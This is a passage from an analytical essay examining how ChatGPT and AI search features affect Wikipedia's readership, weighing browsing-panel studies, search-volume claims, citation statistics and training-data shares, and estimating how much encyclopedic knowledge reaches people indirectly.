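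An outage would still measure only what people do when they expect ChatGPT to return soon. Some would wait, and others would open Gemini. People who have lost the habit of opening Wikipedia might not think of it in those few hours, although they could have been regular readers if ChatGPT had never existed.

### A randomised experiment

Comparing people who use ChatGPT with people who don't can't replace such tests because, as Shi and colleagues caution, households choose when to adopt ChatGPT and may do so when they have more to look up. The best design would therefore assign access at random. Researchers would recruit ChatGPT users who agree to share their browsing, pay a random half of them to give up chatbots on every device for two or three months, and compare how much the two halves read Wikipedia. The ban would have to cover rival chatbots, or the experiment would mostly measure the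 effect of switching from ChatGPT to Gemini. Both halves would keep AI Overviews, so these could not account for the difference.

It would need many participants, because most people read Wikipedia rarely. Henner's figures imply about 2.5 page views a month per internet user. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 16 × σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation of monthly views, a measure of how much people differ, and δ is the change to be detected. If σ is 10, which is only a guess but plausible when a few people read a great deal, detecting a 10% change (0.25 views) takes 16 × 100 / 0.0625 = 25,600 people in each group. Agarwal and Sen's experiment with AI Overviews had 1,065 participants in all. Adjusting for how much each person read before the experiment could perhaps halve the requirement, and a sample of frequent Wikipedia readers would reduce it further.

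The result would be easy to convert into an effect on Wikipedia's total views. If giving up chatbots made people read Wikipedia 10% more, and those people accounted for a fifth of its views, Wikipedia would have 2% more views without chatbots. Volunteers willing to give up ChatGPT are probably lighter users than most, which would make the estimate too low. Because participants would already have used chatbots for years, the experiment also could not show how much they would have read Wikipedia if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

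## Finding out whether ChatGPT users search the web less

Search engines bring Wikipedia most of its readers, so ChatGPT could cut Wikipedia's traffic if people ask it what they used to type into Google, even without deciding to stop using Wikipedia. The totals that Google and OpenAI announce show very little about whether this is happening. Records that follow the same households over time are better evidence.

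### Google's totals

Similarweb estimated that Google's main site received 82 billion visits in September 2024, about 26 times as many as ChatGPT. Google says that its overall queries kept rising from year to year, according to the BBC's *AI challenges the dominance of Google search*. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in October 2026 that the annual growth rate of queries was "the highest it's been in the last five years", a period that includes all the time since ChatGPT's launch.

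Neither statement includes a number of queries. Google also credits much of the increase to its new AI tools, including AI Mode, its chat-style search. If Google counts each follow-up question as a query, a person who asks AI Mode four questions about Stromboli adds four to the total, even if she would once have made a single search and read the Wikipedia article. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that Google has been absorbing some of this chatbot-style use.

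The one contrary sign is a senior Apple executive's testimony, in an antitrust trial in May 2025, that Google searches through Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in more than 20 years. Both companies could be right, because people also reach Google through its own app and other browsers.

### OpenAI's one-fifth

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said at a dinner in New York on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries was roughly a fifth of Google's. He counts a search whenever someone asks a question and ChatGPT goes to the web for it, as quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Requests to define a term or give simple instructions don't count, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge.

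Ehsan quotes a different definition from the same evening, under which a search is basically anything people would traditionally have used a search engine for. That would include asking ChatGPT what a caldera is, even though ChatGPT can answer without looking it up. ChatGPT also searches the web for many prompts without being asked to.

Fry gave no figure for Google, no period and no region, so the claim can only be checked roughly. Ehsan cites an estimate by the search marketing company Ahrefs that uses 13.7 billion Google searches a day, and a fifth of that is 2.7 billion. In July 2025 ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts of all kinds a day from about 700 million weekly users, or 25 per user per week. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send 4.3 billion prompts a day, and about 64% of those prompts would have to trigger a web search to reach 2.7 billion.

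That share is high but possible. According to MediaPost's *Search Fills the Gaps for AI Chat*, Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with a web search had ranged from 15% to 66.3%, and that it fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. Fry's claim is therefore true only if the share is near the top of that range or users send more prompts than they did in 2025. Because the share varies so much, OpenAI can also raise its "search volume" by releasing a model that searches the web more readily, even if users ask no more questions.

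Other estimates of the same ratio range from 4% to 18%, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Date | What counts as a ChatGPT search | ChatGPT's volume relative to Google's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand Fishkin, a marketing analyst | October 2024 | Every prompt on the website, none in the apps | 5% |
| Raw ratio, from Ahrefs | July 2025 prompts | Every prompt | 18% |
| Information-seeking only | July 2025 | 24% of prompts | 4% |
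| Ahrefs | February 2026 | Prompts like traditional searches | 12% |
| seoClarity, a search marketing company | Not stated | Not stated | 7.5% |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Requests that trigger a web search | about 20% |

Fishkin's figure comes from Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024), which lists his assumptions. The third row applies a result from Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT messages to the raw ratio. Tech Digest reports that result as 24% of conversations in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Much of the growth from 4% or 5% to 20% could be real, since ChatGPT has gained users and people ask it for facts more often. But the first and last rows count different things, so dividing one by the other does not give a growth rate.

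Even a perfectly measured ratio would not show how many searches Google lost. Schwartz found OpenAI's claim surprising because Google says its search volume is at a record high. Both claims can be true if people ask ChatGPT many questions they would never have typed into Google.

### How the total can hold while people switch

Suppose 100 households each make 30 Google searches a week, or 3,000 in all. Ten of them start using ChatGPT and search 39% less, which removes 117 searches. The other 90 search 5% more, perhaps because AI Overviews encourage them to ask longer questions, which adds 135. The total rises to 3,018, so Google can truthfully report growth even though a tenth of these households have moved more than a third of their searching elsewhere.

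The share of people who use Google at all is an even less sensitive measure, because a household that cuts its searches from 100 a month to one still counts as using it. In the Comscore panel of American desktop computers that Shi and colleagues analysed, about 49% of active households searched on Google in any given month between October 2024 and July 2025, while the share that visited ChatGPT rose from 4.6% to a peak of nearly 8%.

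### Rebuilding conversations from web addresses

To see whether people switch from web search to ChatGPT, researchers have to follow the same households before and after they start using ChatGPT. The Comscore records contain the address and time of each browser request, and usually the referrer. They don't contain conversations or searches as such, so Shi and colleagues had to reconstruct both.

A single page can cause dozens of requests for images, scripts and data, so the researchers first kept only successful loads of ordinary web pages, which they call foreground visits. Google searches are then easy to find because the path in a results page's address ends in "search". Every load of a results page counts as a search, including reloads.

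ChatGPT use is harder to measure because ChatGPT runs as one continuous page. But each conversation has its own identifier, which the browser includes in the address it requests whenever someone opens or reloads the conversation. Shi and colleagues based their one-hour rule for sessions on the gaps between these loads. When a household loaded the same conversation twice in a row, the median gap was 13 seconds. When it had opened another conversation in between, the median was 82 minutes. A one-hour cutoff separates most reloads from most returns to an earlier conversation, and a half-hour rule would have produced only 4.9% more sessions.

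The researchers counted foreground visits from ChatGPT or Google to outside websites as referrals. They excluded login pages, advertising systems and similar destinations, and assigned each ChatGPT referral to the conversation the household had opened most recently.

Suppose someone opens a conversation about Stromboli at 12:10, reloads it at 12:11, follows a link to a volcano observatory at 12:14 and returns to the conversation at 14:00 without clicking anything. This counts as two sessions, one with a referral, so the referral rate is 50%.

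This method misses a good deal of ChatGPT use. Of 45,386 households active in all ten months, 9,481 visited ChatGPT's site, but only 5,265 loaded a conversation while logged in and 348 did so without an account. So at least four in ten households that visited the site have no recorded session.

### Whether a session and a query are comparable

The referral rate was 5.4% per conversation for ChatGPT and 31.1% per search for Google. A conversation gave ChatGPT more chances to send someone to a website than a single search gave Google, so the gap is wider when the units match.

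| Comparison | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Session against single query | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| Session against session, when the household was mostly browsing reference sites | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| Single message (July 2025) against single query | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Outside visits per household that used the service, over ten months | 3 | 108 |

For the second row, Shi and colleagues grouped Google queries less than an hour apart into sessions and looked at the other sites each household visited within half an hour. The third row uses only July 2025, the one month when the data covered individual ChatGPT messages well.

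The last row is the number of referral visits divided by the number of households, so it avoids the published rates, which are hard to reconcile with the visit counts. The data contain 168,111 referral visits from ChatGPT, but 5.4% of the 409,133 sessions is only about 22,000. If all the visits came from those sessions, each session led to more than seven, compared with 1.6 for a Google query that led to any. Many of the referrals probably came from ChatGPT use that the session count misses, although some conversations do lead to several clicks. The 5.4% figure is therefore less reliable than the large gap between the two services.

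People also use the two services for different purposes. Many type their bank's name into Google just to reach its website, and these searches nearly always end in a click, whereas many ChatGPT conversations don't require a website. Shi and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the two services within the same household and amid the same kind of browsing. The gap hardly changed, but nearby browsing is weak evidence of what someone was asking.

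Reference sites like Wikipedia got a larger share of ChatGPT's few referrals than of Google's, by 13 percentage points. The category here also includes health and education sites. In one subgroup, about 17% of visits from conventional search engines went to reference sites. If that holds generally, around 30% of ChatGPT's referrals went to them, and the average household visited them about 18 times from Google in ten months and less than once from ChatGPT, so the larger share can't make up for many lost searches.

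### Searches before and after adoption

Shi and colleagues then tested whether households search less once they use ChatGPT. They dated adoption to the first of at least three consecutive weeks with a ChatGPT session, which excludes people who tried it once, and found 1,008 usable adopters. They compared each group of adopters with households that adopted later, since households that never adopt may be quite different. Each weekly estimate is a difference-in-differences measured against the week before adoption.

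Searches here are loads of results pages on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Adopters made about 35 a week beforehand.

| Weeks since adoption | Change in weekly searches | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 | ±3.8 |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 | ±4.7 |
| 20 to 30 | −13.8 | ±9.1 |

The last row is a fall of 39%, but the margin of error runs from about 13% to 65%.

Before adoption, the two groups' searches did not diverge detectably. But households chose when to adopt. Someone who starts looking for a job in January may open ChatGPT and search more in the same week, then find work and search less in May. The records would show searches rising and then falling even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them. The estimate for weeks 20 to 30 also depends almost entirely on households that adopted before February 2025, because the data end that July and very few later adopters had reached their twentieth week.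 If many of these early adopters were students, the summer holidays would have reduced their searching more than that of the later adopters they are compared with.

A second comparison tests whether ChatGPT Search speeds up the change. People without accounts gained access to it on 5 February 2025. Households that adopted ChatGPT after that date were already making about 15 fewer searches a week in weeks 4 to 19, while earlier adopters had hardly changed. But few late adopters were observed for that long. When only the 54 households observed through week 19 are included, the gap over the first 20 weeks falls from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, which is within the margin of error. Holidays and differences between early and late adopters could also explain some of the gap.

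### The opening of ChatGPT Search to people without accounts

The February date allows a better test because OpenAI, not the households, chose it. Shi and colleagues identified 945 households that had used ChatGPT only without logging in, and so gained the search feature that day. They compared these households with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but never ChatGPT. Both groups already used an AI assistant, so a general change in how such people search should have affected both.

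| Households | Change in weekly ChatGPT sessions | Change in weekly searches |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | 0.0 ± 3.7 |
| At most 18.5 searches a week before | +0.11 | −3.7 ± 2.6 |
| More than 18.5 searches a week before | +0.13 | +2.9 ± 6.3 |

The number of searches did not change detectably overall. Households that had searched little cut their searches by 35.8%, from about ten a week to fewer than seven. Those that had searched a lot showed no clear change.

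The test found no overall change, but it could easily have missed a real decline. If the low-search half of the households made 3.7 fewer searches a week and the other half changed nothing, the average would fall by about 1.9, well inside the margin of error.

There are also reasons to doubt the fall among low searchers. Each group made only about 0.1 extra ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace some 34 searches. The most likely explanation is that the session count misses nearly all use by people without accounts, because their conversations seldom produce the web address the method relies on. In that case, the extra sessions may partly come from people who created accounts, and the records can't show how much more those without accounts used ChatGPT. An alternative estimate, which uses all 18 earlier weeks as the baseline instead of one, puts the fall at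 2.8 searches, or about 27%. Shi and colleagues call their inference exploratory because they chose the method and the split by earlier searching after comparing alternatives.

They suggest that the two kinds of household search for different things. Searches by low searchers led more often to online tools, such as a maths solver, and to companies' product pages, while searches by high searchers led more often to social media and adult sites, which a chatbot can't replace. After February, visits from search to online tools fell by an estimated 46%, and visits to brands' own sites by 27%. With the alternative method, both estimated falls shrink to about 10% and are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

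The same method gives a fall of 39.5% for reference sites, the category that includes Wikipedia. The researchers don't interpret this estimate because the two groups' visits to these sites were already diverging before February. The alternative method gives a rise of 1.5%.

### Earlier studies that seem to disagree

Two other studies of Comscore's American panel seem to reach opposite conclusions. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 households that started using chatbots in late 2022 and 2023. Their searches declined gradually and, from about the twentieth week, were more than 20% below the earlier level. The researchers found no sign that chatbots and search were complements.

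Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, used the panel's records from 2019 to 2024 and found a brief rise in searching around the time people adopted chatbots, and a lasting rise in the number of different websites they visited. The researchers conclude that chatbots can complement search.

| Study | Years of data | Searches soon after adoption | Searches later |
|---|---|---|---|
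| Padilla and colleagues | 2022–2023 | Slow decline | More than 20% lower from about week 20 |
| Gholami and colleagues | 2019–2024 | Short rise | Rise fades |
| Shi and colleagues | October 2024 to July 2025 | 9 more a week | 14 fewer a week, or 39% |

How long a study follows users explains part of the difference. If Shi and colleagues' estimates are spread evenly within each period, a study that averaged the first eight weeks after adoption would find a rise of about 1.6 searches a week. For the same households, a study that averaged the first 20 weeks would find a fall of 2.8 searches a week, and one that averaged all 31 weeks would find a fall of 6.7, or 19%.

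It can't explain everything, because Padilla and colleagues had enough weeks of data to see an early rise and report none. The people who adopted in 2023 were also different. Many were students or technically minded, and UCLA Anderson Review points out that they overlapped heavily with the users of sites such as Stack Overflow. The chatbots were different too. Almost none could look up a web page, so they sent hardly anyone to other sites and gave people less reason to search for more. If people who search little cut back while people who search a lot don't, as the February test suggests, a study's average also depends on how many of each it includes.

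The lasting rise in websites visited is not evidence against substitution. A person who replaces ten searches with one conversation may spend the time saved on other sites, as Gholami and colleagues suggest. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), another study of browsing records, found that total and leisure browsing increased after households adopted ChatGPT, while productive browsing did not change significantly. Taken at face value, its estimates mean that leisure time online grew about four and a half times, and it is hard to believe that a chatbot caused so large an increase. Adoption probably coincided with other changes in those households.

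Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 American volunteers in 2025. Sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine covered an average of 20.8 websites, compared with 17.1 for sessions with only a search engine and about six for those with only a chatbot. This is weak evidence that chatbots make people explore more, because longer sessions are more likely to include both tools and also tend to include more websites. A session lasts until 30 minutes pass without activity, so it can cover a whole evening online.

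People use ChatGPT and search engines together. In Shi and colleagues' data, 79% of ChatGPT sessions had a visit to or from a search engine within half an hour, but only 3% of Google sessions had a chatbot visit that close in time. Most searches therefore had no ChatGPT conversation near enough in time to have prompted them.

Padilla and colleagues could see what people typed into search engines but not into chatbots. Both short and long searches for information fell, as did searches phrased as questions, but searches for a single brand name did not. People use brand-name searches to reach a website they already have in mind. This pattern is consistent with chatbots replacing the searches they can answer. It is harder to attribute to a job hunt or a busy month, which should affect both kinds of search.

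These are also the searches that lead to Wikipedia. If search supplies about three-quarters of Wikipedia's visits and adopters made 20% fewer of each kind of search that leads there, their visits should have fallen by about 15%. Padilla and colleagues found a significant effect on Stack Overflow but not on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia result covers 1,634 people who made at least ten requests to the site in a year, and many of them would have visited too rarely for a 15% fall to be detectable. It's also possible that early adopters mostly moved programming and writing questions to chatbots and kept looking up topics such as volcanoes.

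### What desktop records leave out

Of the three studies of searching, only the one by Gholami and colleagues covers mobile users as well as desktop ones. The other two rely on desktop computers in the United States, so they miss what people do on their phones. Someone who has used the ChatGPT app since 2023 and first opens the website in March 2025 counts as a new adopter in March. If she had already cut her searching, the comparison finds little change and understates the effect. The studies could just as easily overstate it. A person who buys a better phone may move both her searches and her chats to it, and the records would show fewer searches on her laptop even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them.

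The panel records what browsers request, so it leaves out apps, even those people use on a computer. A household that installs OpenAI's desktop program for ChatGPT may therefore seem to have stopped using ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues also identify a household by a single machine, so the data effectively omit a second laptop in the same home.

Even if the data covered every device, they would show that a conversation took place but not what it was about. A household that searches for volcanoes in the autumn and recipes in the spring, and talks to ChatGPT about its tax return throughout, would look the same in the data as one that moved its volcano questions to ChatGPT.

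## Estimating how much encyclopedic knowledge people receive indirectly

A lost visit to Wikipedia shows at most that someone met one need elsewhere or gave up on it. It doesn't show that the answer came from Wikipedia, and traffic data don't capture questions that would never have led to a visit. When the woman in Chicago asked ChatGPT why Stromboli erupts so regularly, the answer may have paraphrased Wikipedia's article, a volcanologist's paper, or a mixture of sources that nobody could separate.

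Lost visits and indirect access therefore overlap only in part.

| Without the AI answer, the person would have | Answer rests on Wikipedia | Answer rests on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the Wikipedia article | Lost visit and indirect access | Lost visit only |
| Looked elsewhere or not asked | Indirect access only | Neither |

Wikimedia's logs can at best show the total of the top row. Indirect access is the total of the middle column, which could be much larger or smaller than the top row's. Analysts try to estimate indirect access from Wikipedia's share of training data, citations in AI answers and crawler traffic.

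### Wikipedia's share of training data

A common estimate is that Wikipedia makes up 3% to 5% of ChatGPT's training data. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) repeats this estimate from a 2023 source. ChatGPT has run on many models since then, so the figure is weak evidence about the current ones.

Some research models come with a full account of their training data, measured in tokens (words and pieces of words). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the data mix for the open OLMo 2 models, which includes Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. *SwaFlow* (2026) gives token counts for Dolma 3, a newer mix from the same family. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports training small experimental models on a far smaller mix.

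| Training mix | Wikipedia text, billions of tokens | All text, billions of tokens | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, with Wikibooks | 3.7 | about 3,900 | 0.1% |
| Dolma 3, English Wikipedia | 2.7 | 6,354 | 0.04% |
| Small experimental models | 3.6 | 60 | 6.0% |

Wikipedia's share of the training text varies by a factor of about 140, but the amount of Wikipedia text hardly changes because English Wikipedia has a limited number of words. The share mostly reflects how much other text the developers added, so a small share is not evidence that a model learned little from Wikipedia.

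Wikipedia's share of a collection can also differ from its share of the text a model trains on. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier collection, tested a mix that counted Wikipedia, academic papers and books twice. A training run of 2 trillion tokens on the Dolma 3 mix, however, uses only about 30% of the Wikipedia text, according to *SwaFlow*'s figures. Developers may then add a training stage with quite different data, such as the 100 billion tokens described in *Olmo 3* (2025), which were chosen to improve particular skills.

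Knowing Wikipedia's exact share of the training data would not show what share of a model's answers comes from it. Other websites copy and paraphrase Wikipedia, so its text also reaches models through general web data. Wikipedia itself summarises books, papers and news reports, many of which are in the training data too. A model that gives Stromboli's height correctly may have been trained on hundreds of texts that state it.

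Tests of what models can recall give a rough idea of how much they could pass on. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) drew on a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia pages and found that open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) recalled roughly half of the people, places and things tested. The models behind ChatGPT probably recall more. But these tests don't show whether a model learned the information from Wikipedia or from another source.

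European law may eventually produce better data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must list the top 10% of domains they scraped, or fewer for small companies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began in August 2026. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the research group AIAL assessed 80 of these summaries and reported vague and incomplete information. Even a complete list would confirm that a company had scraped Wikipedia, which few people doubt, but would not show how much its answers depend on Wikipedia.

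### Citations

Citations look like better evidence because they appear in the answers themselves. The most widely quoted figure, 47.9%, is Wikipedia's share of citations among ChatGPT's ten most-cited sources, though it is often reported as Wikipedia's share of all ChatGPT citations. It comes from Profound (2025), a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. Profound analysed 680 million citations from ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and the AI search engine Perplexity between August 2024 and June 2025.

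In Profound's tables, Wikipedia received 7.8% of all ChatGPT citations, and the top ten sites together received 16.3%. The popular 47.9% figure is Wikipedia's share of the top ten's citations (7.8 divided by 16.3), so it excludes the 83.7% of citations that went to other sites.

Several other percentages are in circulation, each with its own denominator.

| Wikipedia's figure | Share of what | Who counted | Period |
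|---|---|---|---|
| 47.9% | ChatGPT citations to its ten most-cited sites | Profound | August 2024 to June 2025 |
| 7.8% | All ChatGPT citations | Profound | August 2024 to June 2025 |
| 5% | All ChatGPT citations, US users | Profound | October to December 2025 |
| 18% | ChatGPT conversations with at least one citation, US users | Profound | October to December 2025 |
| About 55%, then under 20% | ChatGPT answers to test prompts | Semrush | July to October 2025 |
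| 0.6% | All citations in AI Overviews | Profound | August 2024 to June 2025 |

The 5% and the 18% both describe conversations with citations. These had about six citations each, and 5% of the citations were to Wikipedia, so they cited an average of 0.3 Wikipedia pages each. Since only 18% of the conversations cited Wikipedia, those that did cited about 1.7 of its pages each.

Profound also reports that about 18% of all ChatGPT conversations triggered a web search. If nearly all of those ended with citations, 18% of 18%, or about 3% of all conversations, cited Wikipedia, far below 47.9%. This estimate is for late 2025, and MediaPost reported that the share of sessions with a search has varied widely.

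Citation rates can change within weeks even when people ask the same questions. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) tracked 230,000 prompts every week. In September 2025, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited Wikipedia fell from roughly 55% to under 20%, while Google's AI Mode stayed near 2% or 3%. Many marketers blamed a change in how Google serves its search results, but Semrush's head of organic and AI visibility thought OpenAI was more likely trying to avoid citing a few sites too often. Under either explanation, the amount of encyclopedic knowledge ChatGPT's users received did not fall by two thirds.

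The choice of questions also affects which sites are cited. Profound's lists for ChatGPT and AI Overviews include the software review site G2, the consultancy Gartner and the personal finance site NerdWallet, which suggests that its prompts lean towards things companies sell. Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia together received 4.7% of citations in its AI Overviews data, but 15% in Pew Research Center's record of real searches by Americans. Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026) reports, using Profound's data, that LinkedIn was the most cited site for professional queries. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) put 651 queries to several assistants and found that 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites. About 69% of ChatGPT's answers in that study had a citation, while 18% of real conversations triggered a search, so test prompts can't be treated as ordinary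 use.

A citation is also weak evidence of where the knowledge came from. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right in 85.0%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right in 93.7%. The paper also refers to growing evidence that AI citations often fail to support the claims beside them. Some answers that cite Wikipedia must therefore have come from elsewhere, and many that rest on Wikipedia carry no citation because the model produced them from memory. Counting citations overstates indirect use in the first case and understates it in the second, and nobody knows which error is larger.

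### Crawler traffic

Crawler traffic is an even poorer measure of reuse. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper commissioned by Wikimedia's Swiss chapter, reports that page loads by crawlers that identify themselves peaked at 5.9 billion in October 2023 and had fallen to 3.5 billion by March 2026. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew roughly ninefold over about the same period. Some crawling has moved to programs that don't identify themselves, and a chatbot can use one copy of an article in any number of answers. The white paper attributes much of the growth in Wikimedia's download volume to scraping of Wikimedia Commons, which holds images and other media rather than encyclopedia text.

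### How many ChatGPT messages ask for information

An estimate can also start from what people ask. Chatterji and colleagues counted an average of 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in the week ending 26 June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to classify by topic one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations. The model also received up to ten earlier messages for context, and no person read any of the messages.

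The "Seeking Information" category made up 24% of messages by July 2025. It includes questions about people and current events, but also searches for products and recipes, so an encyclopedia would answer only some of these queries.

The share of messages that count as requests for information depends on how they are classified. A classification by type of work activity put 19.3% of the same kind of sample under "Getting Information". A classification by what the user wanted put 49% under "Asking", which includes requests for advice, such as how to choose a health plan. Tutoring or teaching, which is counted separately from Seeking Information, made up 10.2% of messages, but it can include questions Wikipedia answers, such as how volcanoes form.

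The sample excludes logged-out users, people who said they were under 18 and anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training. Teenagers presumably ask more school questions than adults, so the share of encyclopedic questions may be higher among all users than in the sample.

OpenAI has since extended the data to September 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) gives topic shares in interactive charts and leaves out business accounts. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists information-seeking, practical guidance and writing among the leading uses. Messages per person have probably risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, but that result covers only recent accounts and may not hold for everyone.

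### A bounding calculation

In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT 2,627 million messages a day, or about 79 billion in a 30-day month. If 24% were requests for information, there were 18.9 billion such requests. If an encyclopedia could have answered a tenth of those, ChatGPT handled 1.9 billion encyclopedic questions a month, about 19 times the roughly 100 million monthly search visits that English Wikipedia may have lost to AI Overviews. If an encyclopedia could have answered three-tenths, ChatGPT handled about 57 times as many. The number of encyclopedic questions would equal the number of lost visits only if an encyclopedia could answer about one in 190 of the requests, which is implausibly few.

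The multiple is easy to misread. The 100 million visits are an estimate of Google's effect in 2024, and the messages are ChatGPT's in 2025, so the comparison shows only relative scale. It doesn't mean that 19 people got an answer from Wikipedia for each one who stopped visiting. To get closer to indirect access, the calculation needs two more assumptions:

N = M × q × e × w / k

N is the number of encyclopedic needs that ChatGPT met from Wikipedia in a month. M is the number of messages, q is the share of messages that seek information, and e is the share of those that an encyclopedia could answer. Of the resulting answers, w is the share that are based on Wikipedia. Because a person may send several messages about one need, as the woman in Chicago did when she sent four about one volcano, k is the number of messages per need.

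| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, messages a month | 79 billion | 79 billion | 129 billion |
| q, share seeking information | 19% | 24% | 34% |
| e, share an encyclopedia could answer | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| w, share resting on Wikipedia | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| k, messages per need | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| N, needs met from Wikipedia | 19 million | 1.4 billion | 26 billion |
| N relative to 100 million lost visits | 0.2 | 14 | 260 |

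The high case assumes 1.2 billion weekly users sending messages at the 2025 rate per person, and adds tutoring to the information-seeking share. The values of e, w and k are guesses in every column.

The high estimate is about 1,400 times the low one. The figures from OpenAI, M and q, together account for a factor of about three, and the guesses account for the remaining factor of 480. More precise counts of ChatGPT's messages would therefore barely narrow the range. Measuring e or w would help most, and anyone who has the conversations could measure either.

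In the middle case, 3.6% of all messages get an answer that relies on Wikipedia. As an outside comparison, Profound's figures imply that about 3% of conversations cite it. The agreement is partly luck, because a conversation contains several messages and many answers come from the model's memory without a citation, but it makes the extremes look less likely than the middle case.

Google may well pass on more of Wikipedia's content than ChatGPT does. If Google handles 13.7 billion searches a day and 18% of them produce an AI Overview, as in Pew's American data from March 2025, it would show 74 billion Overviews a month. If 2% of those cited Wikipedia, about the rate Semrush found for AI Mode, that would be 1.5 billion a month, roughly the same as the middle case for ChatGPT. Pew's data suggest that the true citation rate is higher. However, many people scroll past an Overview without reading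 it, while hardly anyone ignores a reply from ChatGPT.

### Whether Wikipedia's content reaches more people than ever

Henner writes that "our content is probably reaching more people than ever", through search snippets, assistants, apps and voice devices. He gives no figures, and a few paragraphs later he says Wikimedia is "flying blind" on the question.

The claim is easier to defend for the number of people than for the amount they read. The Wikimedia Foundation's estimate of 1.5 billion monthly readers is 150 million below one of its two device averages for 2020 and 560 million below the other. To make up the difference, 150 million to 560 million people who never open Wikipedia would need to receive something from it once a month. That seems likely, since 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products every week and billions use Google. But the comparison is biased toward the present, because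 in 2020 people were already reading Wikipedia's text in Google's fact panels and hearing it from smart speakers, and nobody counted them.

The amount of encyclopedic knowledge people receive indirectly is much less certain. Tarkowski and Valdelli report 12.4 billion human pageviews in May 2026, the lowest month since Wikimedia's current data began in 2015 and about 4 billion below the 2020 monthly average of more than 16 billion. The middle estimate for ChatGPT and the rough figure for AI Overviews total 2.9 billion answers, somewhat less than that decline, while the high estimate for ChatGPT alone is about six times the decline. An answer also differs from a pageview, because a reader who opens the article on Stromboli can see its history, its sources and a link to Etna, while someone who asks for the height gets a number.

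AI companies already hold most of the data that would settle the matter.

| Data | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for which an assistant or AI Overview loaded or used a Wikipedia page, by month and language | OpenAI, Google | The size of the look-up route |
| People who received at least one such answer in the month | OpenAI, Google | Whether reach has grown |
| Share of messages that an encyclopedia could answer | OpenAI | The value of e |
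| Answers to the same questions from models trained with and without Wikipedia | Model developers | How much answers from memory depend on Wikipedia |

The third would take OpenAI little work. Its researchers already use a language model to sort messages according to written instructions, and they could add one question to those instructions. The last would be expensive for a large model, but outside researchers could try it on a small one, since the OLMo family's training data are public. They would also have to remove the copies of Wikipedia in the web data, or the model would learn much of the same text anyway.

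The Foundation has begun with referrals, which it can count itself. Its 2026–27 plan includes an attribution framework, a set of guidelines for services that display Wikipedia's content. Datta explains that staff intend to use data sent by readers' browsers to count the people who arrive from sites that follow the guidelines. The plan also aims for partnerships with at least four companies that would feature the content with proper credit. This will improve the measurement of referrals, but it can't measure the use that matters most here, which involves no click.

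Henner wants Wikimedia to publish measures of reuse alongside pageviews, so that volunteers can see their influence even when people read their work elsewhere. That would need the cooperation of the companies that reuse the content. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service for large reusers, might give the Foundation some leverage, because a contract can require reports on reuse, which a free licence doesn't.

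### Whether lost readers weaken Wikipedia

Indirect access depends on volunteers who keep the articles accurate, and most volunteers start as readers. Wikimedia also raises much of its money from readers, through banners on the pages. If volunteers and donations decline along with visits, AI assistants will eventually be drawing on a worse encyclopedia. Tarkowski and Valdelli write that nobody has precisely measured how much search traffic contributed to Wikimedia's donations and new editors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

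New account registrations fell 36% in Henner's figures, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Human pageviews fell only 9% over those years, and less than that after allowing for the disguised bots in the 2016 count. If registrations had fallen in proportion to views, they would have dropped by about 29,000 a month, a quarter of the actual 115,000. Most of the decline happened because readers became less likely to register, from about one registration per 51,000 views to one per 73,000.

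The move to phones is a plausible reason for the drop in registrations. Desktop views fell 38% over the same period, by the earlier estimate from Henner's data, almost exactly as much as registrations. The match could be a coincidence, but editing a long article on a phone is awkward, and the Foundation's plan includes a goal of getting more newcomers to make constructive edits from mobile devices.

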